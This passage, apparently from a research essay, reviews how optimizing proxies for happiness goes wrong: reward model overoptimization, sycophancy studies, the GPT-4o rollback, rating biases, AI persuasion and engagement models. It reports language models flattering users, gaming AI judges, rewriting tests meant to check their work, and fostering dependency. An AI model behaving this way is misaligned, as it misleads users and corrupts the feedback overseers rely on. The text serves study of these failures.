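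Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would be very unlikely to lead from one to the other, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy fails if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In the worked example, with a random choice as the reference, W would pass with 10 options and fail with 100 or 1,000. This test is closer to what a developer needs to know, but its result depends on how widely the system can search.

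### Limited resources and limited optimization

The philosopher Sven Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* how a proxy can do harm even without anything like a hook. He builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, improving any of them uses limited resources, and the proxy covers only some of them. They proved that maximizing the proxy eventually pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, because resources spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

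In Neth's example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither below zero. A planner who can measure only happiness maximizes it and ends up with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each, so maximizing the same proxy can do harm or good depending on the starting point. Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy will eventually make things worse if the world has some of an unmeasured feature and losing all of it would be worse than the current state.

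Hooks that do not directly reduce enjoyment can still lead to less of it, because designers and users have limited time. A company that rewards only engagement has a reason to shift effort from making its product enjoyable to making its cues stronger.

Neth's results concern the long run. He accepts that a proxy can improve things for a while and "might be okay if you don't optimize too hard". He considers a strategy of pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when true value starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. This strategy's weakness is that somebody has to notice the fall, which may come late or have other causes.

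For happiness, this requires a *held-out measure*, which the system never optimizes and developers use only to check the result. Garrabrant suggests something similar for regressional effects, using one proxy to make a choice and a second, with independent errors, to estimate the choice's true value. A held-out measure helps only if it tracks something different from the target. Return visits would be a poor check on clicks, for example, because both mainly track wanting. Optimizing several proxies together, such as their average, can also help, but Neth points out that they can still all miss the same thing.

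### What happens in trained AI systems

Many developers of language models use a reward model as a proxy for human approval. They train it to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the reward model's score with a "gold" score that stood in for true quality. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

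They also described a possible causal effect. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then write longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

Later research gives reason to take the warning seriously. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey evidence of language models that write needlessly long answers, agree with users to please them, exploit the biases of AI judges and, in programming tasks, rewrite the tests meant to check their work. They also cite evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can deceive in other settings. They propose that these behaviors arise because a single score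 discards most of what people care about, and because strong optimization pushes a model toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The survey organizes other people's findings and does not test this explanation.

The most relevant of these behaviors for happiness is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. A system that flatters people can raise their ratings without doing much else for them.

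Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, examine the effect of optimization pressure mathematically. In the training method they study, the model maximizes

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

The penalty λ determines how far training may move the model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. So if the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer's weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy grows as its errors get larger and as λ falls, which accounts for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

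They also tested a simpler method, best-of-N, in which the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The worked example used the same procedure, with N as the number of options. On safety and summarization tasks, best-of-N came close to the largest reward gain theoretically possible for a given distance from the original model, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. A simple search can therefore optimize strongly without further training. A small N or a large λ limits the damage from a bad proxy, but it also limits how much a good proxy can improve the system.

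## Self-reported satisfaction

Developers already train AI systems on a form of self-reported satisfaction when they use people's choices between two answers to train a reward model, or users' thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's replies. Ratings are an attractive target because nobody has to infer feelings from clicks or faces. But people form a rating in several steps, and at each step a system can raise the rating without improving what is being rated.

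### How a person arrives at a rating

The World Values Survey, which had reached 80 countries by 2008, asks people to rate their lives from 1 to 10. Nobody can review a whole life in a few seconds, so people go by whatever they recall, which depends on their mood and on what the interviewer just asked. When asked about a single episode, such as a holiday, they mostly recall its peak and its end.

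People answering a satisfaction question compare what they recall with their standard, which can change. A small flat that delighted someone at twenty may disappoint the same person at forty. Respondents then turn the result into a number. Some people never give a 10, and many will raise a low score if they think it will hurt somebody's feelings. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) lists known sources of error in these methods: question order, wording, the response scale, mood and the information people happen to consider.

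A rough formula keeps these influences apart:

R = E − S + m + p

R is the rating, E is how good the recalled experience seems, S is the standard, m is the effect of mood at the moment of answering, and p is politeness. People don't actually calculate this sum, and mood also affects what they recall. Wanting can affect E, because someone who has just reached a cliffhanger may mistake eagerness to see the next episode for enjoyment of the last one.

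Better experiences raise R by raising E. A system can also raise R by improving the user's mood just before the question, lowering S, or persuading the user to judge the same experience more favorably. It can raise the average R without affecting anyone's answer by changing who answers and when.

### Pleasing people when they give the rating

Flattery is the best-studied way to raise ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. They ran the tests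 between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe newer models.

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, meaning that they published their plans in advance. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

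People who talked to the flattering version rated its responses about 9 percent higher, trusted it more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. But they also rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used written scenarios in which the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on judgment were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

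Both ratings and intended reuse rose with flattery, so a developer comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. In one experiment, participants gave identical replies lower ratings when told that an AI had written them, but flattery distorted their judgment just as much.

The experiments have two weaknesses. Every chatbot or reply either approved or disapproved, so part of the difference in ratings may come from participants marking down disapproval rather than rewarding flattery. In the live conversations, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right and had little to apologize for.

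A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

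OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. The company had let a small number of users try the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were good, as one would expect from a test that relied on much the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model and will let concerns about its behavior block the release even when user tests look good.

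### Choosing when and whom to ask

Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations go well and receive an average rating of 8, while the other half go badly and receive an average of 4. If the company collects a rating after every conversation, the average is 6. If it collects ratings after only 90 percent of the good conversations and 30 percent of the bad ones, the average is (0.9 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) / 1.2 = 7, even though the conversations are the same.

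Satisfaction ratings can become skewed without anyone planning it. A program that learns when users are most likely to respond to a rating request may end up asking mostly after successes. Dissatisfied users also leave, and then nobody asks them for ratings. A thumbs button has a related weakness, since it counts only people who feel like pressing it, and they may differ from those who don't.

### Moving the comparison standard

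In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) fixed one weakness in the earlier flattery experiments by including a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives, and they followed people for longer. In their main trial, 1,364 American adults used a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

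Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the flattering one felt better after their conversations, found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had labeled this measure exploratory in advance. The flattered users spent as much time with other people as before, so the change was in how they judged that time.

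The flattering chatbot probably changed the standard by which people judged their social lives. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in social satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the difference on its own. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but could not randomly assign the gap.

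In the formula, S had risen for friends and family, so users rated the same friendships lower. Ratings of the chatbot would not show this drop, and neither would a general measure of mood, since the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' emotional wellbeing.

Giving people a choice did not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other participants hold short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6 percent of the choices. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. These participants had not experienced three weeks of flattery or learned of its effects.

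A preference for flattery may be reasonable for some people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing deliberately bad ideas. But users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirmation and found it supportive. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to remove flattery entirely. Forum posts can't show whether the comfort lasted, and other users on the forum thought isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on it.

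A system could also raise satisfaction ratings by lowering the standards people use to judge their lives. An assistant trained to increase life satisfaction might encourage its users to expect less from their jobs and marriages. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can change a person's standards, but it does not show that one would learn to lower them to score well.

### Persuasion

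An assistant could also persuade its users to give a higher rating. The best evidence of how well this might work comes from politics and fundraising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the proposal by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

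The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more when they were more persuasive. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

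The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human typist, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracies, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

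These experiments are direct evidence that a short conversation can change a self-report, since agreement with a policy is one. They are only indirect evidence about satisfaction, because people know more about their own lives than about most policies and would more easily notice false claims about their lives. But an assistant would not need false claims to raise reported satisfaction, since it could mention a user's promotion and leave out their debts.

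Persuading people to rate their lives more highly can sometimes be legitimate. A good counselor may help someone see that their life is going better than they thought, and the higher rating that follows is sincere and perhaps more accurate. A reasonable test is whether the person still holds the new view once nobody is arguing for it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. However, an assistant that people talk to every day could keep renewing its effect, which the experiments did not test.

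### Governments and happiness indexes

Economists debated a similar question about governments long before anyone asked it about chatbots. In the 1970s, Bhutan announced that it wanted to maximize Gross National Happiness instead of national income, and by 2008 the United Kingdom and Australia had committed to producing national measures of wellbeing. Frey and Stutzer support collecting such data and signed a call for national indicators, but they oppose having governments maximize the total. In a related paper, they argue that doing so ignores people's incentives and reduces citizens to "metric stations".

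Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, argues that making a happiness index a policy target would give governments reason to manipulate it, for example by surveying people just after a tax rebate, and give citizens less reason to answer truthfully. An opponent of the government gains nothing by exaggerating their misery while nobody acts on the index, but might once budgets or reputations depend on it. Similarly, if a thumbs-down regularly produces a longer or more careful second answer, chatbot users may press it even when the first answer was fine.

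A single survey question can be a poor target even when everyone answers honestly. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball welcome wellbeing surveys, but argue that they aren't yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. Kimball published a passage cut from their paper as *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* on Supply Side Liberal. The passage cites an earlier experiment with hypothetical choices, in which people were more likely to choose options with a higher income than to expect those options to make them happier or more satisfied. Kimball takes this as a sign that satisfaction questions give too little weight to things that money buys. If the questions also give too little weight to the future or to people abroad, a well-meaning government that maximizes the answers would spend too little on education and foreign aid, and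 the index would rise while the things it underweights decline.

The argument depends on treating choices as the better guide to what people value. Frey and Stutzer doubt this, because people often lack self-control and mispredict what they will enjoy. If they are right, the people who chose more income may have been mistaken, and the satisfaction question may have been the better guide. Benjamin and his colleagues reply that the gap between choices and predicted satisfaction is systematic and persists where other explanations are less plausible. Incentive salience is also unlikely to explain a choice made on paper, with no reward or cue present. A single satisfaction question probably leaves out something people care about, though how much is uncertain.

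Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to improve the ways people express their preferences, such as voting, instead of maximizing measured happiness for them. The equivalent for AI would be to let users decide how an assistant treats them. But 54.6 percent picked the flattering chatbot, which suggests that user choice alone would not be enough.

### The case for asking people, and better ways to ask

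Self-report is still the only measure in which people say for themselves how happy they are. An observer who infers happiness from a smile or a brain scan can be wrong in ways the person could correct if asked. Frey and Stutzer point out that physiological measures are only as good as the self-reports used to calibrate them. Self-reports also agree with other evidence. People who say they are happy smile more in company, sleep better, and are less likely to die by suicide, and their friends and spouses also describe them as happy.

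Frey and Stutzer argue that how much errors in the answers matter depends on how the data are used. A researcher comparing thousands of people with and without jobs can tolerate differences in mood, because they mostly average out. A system that maximizes ratings will look for ways to put people in a good mood when they answer.

Better survey methods fix some of these faults. Experience sampling prompts people at random moments, so a system can't choose when to ask and people have little time to misremember. The day reconstruction method takes less effort but relies more on memory. Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger used its data to calculate the U-index, the share of the day that a person spends in episodes where the strongest feeling is negative. Someone who never gives a 10 can still say which feeling was strongest, so the U-index is mostly unaffected by differences in how people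 use scales. As a target, it would ignore pleasure, so a system could lower it to zero by making every day mildly pleasant and dull.

Another fix is to ask for ratings later. A pleasant goodbye or a burst of argument would raise an assistant's rating much less if people gave it a month later, judging by how far the effects on political attitudes faded. But people answer delayed questions from memory, which adds its own distortions. Researchers can see the two kinds of error separately by asking both during an experience and long after it.

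Repeating a survey helps only if its questions cover more than the product. In the three-week trial, users of the flattering chatbot rated it well in session after session, and a downside appeared only when they were asked about their social lives. Politeness is easier to deal with, because someone other than the product can ask the questions. Surveying a fixed panel of users, including those who have left, prevents the system from choosing whom to ask.

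A shifted standard is harder to correct, because it affects every later answer, however carefully the question is timed. One possible check is to have people rate the same short descriptions of other people's lives before and after they use a system. If these ratings change, then people's standard, or their use of the scale, has moved, and a change in how they rate their own lives may not mean that those lives have improved or worsened.

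## Engagement and choice

A developer who distrusts ratings can watch what people do instead. Behavioral data is far more plentiful than survey answers, and collecting it doesn't require interrupting users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how two companies have used it. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of behavior, such as replying, reposting or staying on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

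### What clicks, time and return visits record

People click before they see the content, so a click cannot be a reaction to it. It reflects the pull of the headline or thumbnail and what the person expects to find. Time spent is measured while people consume the content, so enjoyment can increase it, but so can a scrolling habit or an autoplaying video. Return visits are more informative because people tend to go back to what they remember enjoying. But notifications can also bring them back, as can a compulsion like the gambling of some Parkinson's patients.

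Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that systems trained on behavior lean toward impulse partly because fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments. These reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system that learns by predicting behavior will learn mostly from them. This is a position paper and does not measure the effect.

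Choices also depend on what people see first. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman reviews, participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with more early downloads became more visible and were then downloaded even more. Different songs became popular in identical setups, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity.

### The revealed-preference defense

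*Revealed preference* is the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. Economists use it to infer decision utility. Its defenders can point out that nobody forces anyone to watch another video. If someone with other things to do stays for an hour, the simplest explanation is that they found the hour worthwhile, and a designer who disagrees is overruling them. Choices may also be more trustworthy than ratings because watching a video takes up the user's time, while rating it takes almost none.

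Some research on social media supports this defense. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often reached politically extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though critics had often blamed YouTube's recommendations. Those users may simply have wanted the videos.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, accept that the assumption is reasonable when people decide deliberately whether to continue, but doubt that people always do. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. They also cite experiments in which people who agreed to stay off social media became no less happy, and some became happier.

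### An impulsive and a reflective system

Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict mathematically. A user sees a stream of items, and an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of whether to continue. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective system can intervene. Otherwise, the reflective system decides by looking ahead and taking the impulsive system's behavior into account. The reflective system also decides whether to visit the platform at all.

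In the model, v is the average value of an item to the reflective system, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective system still wants more. The moreishness, p, is the chance that an item makes the impulsive system continue.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective system is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. In the second, the reflective system has had enough, but the impulsive system keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these items gives the reflective system nothing and costs it W. Adding the phases together gives:

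Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. The table shows some results with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
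| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Sessions double in length in both the second and third rows, so a company that looked only at session length could not tell the two cases apart, even though welfare doubles in one and halves in the other. The last two rows show what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Engagement climbs steadily as the content gets more moreish, then drops to zero when the user decides that visiting is no longer worth it. They prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

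Making content more moreish can raise welfare. If each item's value also rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, welfare is highest at a moreishness of about 0.55, with sessions of about six items. Maximizing engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.94 and sessions to nearly 20 items, leaving welfare at zero. Engagement and welfare therefore rise together only until moreishness reaches about 0.55, after which welfare falls.

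Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case if a single short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. They compare such content to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

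A company could estimate moreishness by asking users how many items they had meant to consume. Users in the third row would say five, but they consumed ten, and the five extra items imply a p of 0.83. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regretted time the target, because it is also zero for someone who never visits.

The impulsive system resembles wanting, since an item can trigger it regardless of the item's value. But the reflective system's welfare differs from liking. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones, and their model counts no benefit from items consumed after that system would prefer to stop. Someone who enjoys an extra hour of cat videos but disapproves of it counts as worse off.

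The model may also overestimate how readily users quit, because it assumes that the reflective system alone decides whether to visit. If a phone notification can trigger a visit in the same way that one item triggers the next, users may keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out how past consumption changes the user, which models of addictive substances include.

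### Enrichment and temptation

A later model deals with which items people choose instead of how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two properties, which can differ from user to user. Enrichment is the value a person gets from consuming the item, and temptation is its immediate appeal. The person picks the available option with the highest score:

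Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform, such as sleeping, studying or gambling. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings follow a similar formula with a higher λ, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. The difference between a person's ratings and choices helps a platform estimate how tempting each item is.

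Recommending the most enriching item is pointless if the person will choose something else. One of the three researchers, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and someone is about to gamble online, which scores 0 for enrichment and 7 for temptation. Their choice score for gambling is 5.25. A lecture that scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation has a choice score of 3.5, so they gamble even if the platform recommends it. They would choose a popular science show with 6 on both over gambling, because its choice score is 6. They would also choose a cat video with 2 for enrichment and 8 for temptation, which has a choice score of 6.5, but it enriches them less than the show. If the platform recommends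 both, they pick the cat video, so an extra recommendation can do harm.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the person will do something else. For a student who should be revising for an exam, this may mean recommending something dull. In their simulations, this strategy beat recommendations that relied only on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation. Click-based recommendations beat ratings-based ones when the alternatives outside the platform were more tempting and less enriching, because they kept people away from those alternatives. A measure of wanting can therefore sometimes be the better target.

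The simulations cannot show that the model describes real people, since the simulated users follow its rules. Anwar and colleagues also used 32 million film ratings from MovieLens, but the data do not record which films people saw recommended, so they had to simulate those choices too. They assumed that temptation does not affect the ratings. That may be reasonable for films, but the flattery experiments show why it would be risky to assume the same about chatbot ratings.

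### Engagement and stated preference on social media

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real engagement-based system gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, without displaying them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, answering questions that included how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

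This design helps answer the revealed-preference defense. Comparing the algorithm's picks with a chronological feed rules out people's choice of whom to follow as an explanation. The ratings of each post also address the possibility that people want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them.

The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24 each). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, since companies favor designs that keep users coming back.

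Participants did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them, yet Twitter's own randomized experiments found that the algorithm's feed increases the time people spend on the site. The researchers also assembled a third feed from the posts people said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more views they already agreed with. Stated preferences, like the reflective system's judgments, do not measure momentary pleasure, and participants rated the posts in a survey rather than while scrolling.

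Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which William Brady and his colleagues asked people about enjoyment directly. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterward.

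After the election, users of the feed that limited extreme posters reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, shared or pressed the like button. The experiment therefore shows that ranking by predicted engagement can reduce enjoyment, but not that it increased those forms of engagement. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the third feed changed several things at once.

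### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

The most direct test of whether wanting and liking separate in people who use AI is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025, revised 2026). They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

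The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B as it generated text. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more talkative about its supposed feelings and more eager to build a bond, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They multiplied the vector by λ (unrelated to the λ in *Recommendation and Temptation*), which they set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of those. Tests showed that the steering held up when users asked the model to change its style.

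The researchers also randomly assigned each person a topic, either personal matters or British policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounted for more than half of the narrowing. Participants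 rated neither kind more helpful than the other.

The researchers measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that their conversations had finished. People who used relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. People who had used those versions also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

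Appeal, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. A developer who tuned a chatbot's warmth to maximize its appeal would therefore also end up near the dose that produces the most attachment. The researchers scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased over that period. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

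Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend in liking (the likeability and engagingness ratings) and a trend in wanting (sadness at parting) for each person, then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23.0 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. They calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be in one group instead of another for one more person to show this pattern. It was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and also 23 for personal conversations compared with political ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points in each case. It was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points, for personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot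 compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

Emotional health, which combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, did not improve. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Social health did not differ reliably either. People's mood rose 2.5 points more after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit faded over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

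### How strong the evidence for decoupling is

The four groups in the table are weaker evidence of *decoupling* (two quantities that usually move together ceasing to do so) than they first appear. Wanting rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 percent of people would have had both rising wanting and falling liking, but only 23.0 percent did, so wanting and liking still tended to move together. The sorting also ignores the size of each trend, so a tiny decline in liking counts the same as a large one. The comparison between randomly assigned chatbots is better evidence, because chance alone should produce the pattern equally often in each group. It shows a modest effect, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase.

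The researchers' measures of wanting are a larger problem. Sadness that something has ended is not incentive salience, and people may be sad to lose a thing because they like it. An intention to seek companionship is a conscious desire, which is also distinct from incentive salience. Usage could not show how much people wanted the chatbot, because the researchers paid them to talk to it on a fixed schedule.

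Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. The question asked whether they were sad that the week's conversations had finished, and in the last week those were also their final conversations with the chatbot. This timing fits anticipated loss at least as well as wanting that grew over four weeks. But sadness rose more steeply with relationship-seeking chatbots, so the approaching end cannot be the whole explanation unless people mind losing a warmer chatbot more.

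In their one behavioral test, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). Goodbyes were most common at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, but relationship-seeking versions as a group did not produce significantly more of them than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Politeness or curiosity could explain some of these goodbyes. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the month-long or single-conversation study.

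The measure of liking is also open to question. The drop from 11 points to 4 is in participants' ratings of the chatbot on a scale from "boring" to "engaging". Engagement as behavior mainly tracks wanting, and the rating may include some eagerness to continue, although it is still closer to liking than a count of messages would be. If the rating is classed as wanting, then one sign of wanting faded while another grew.

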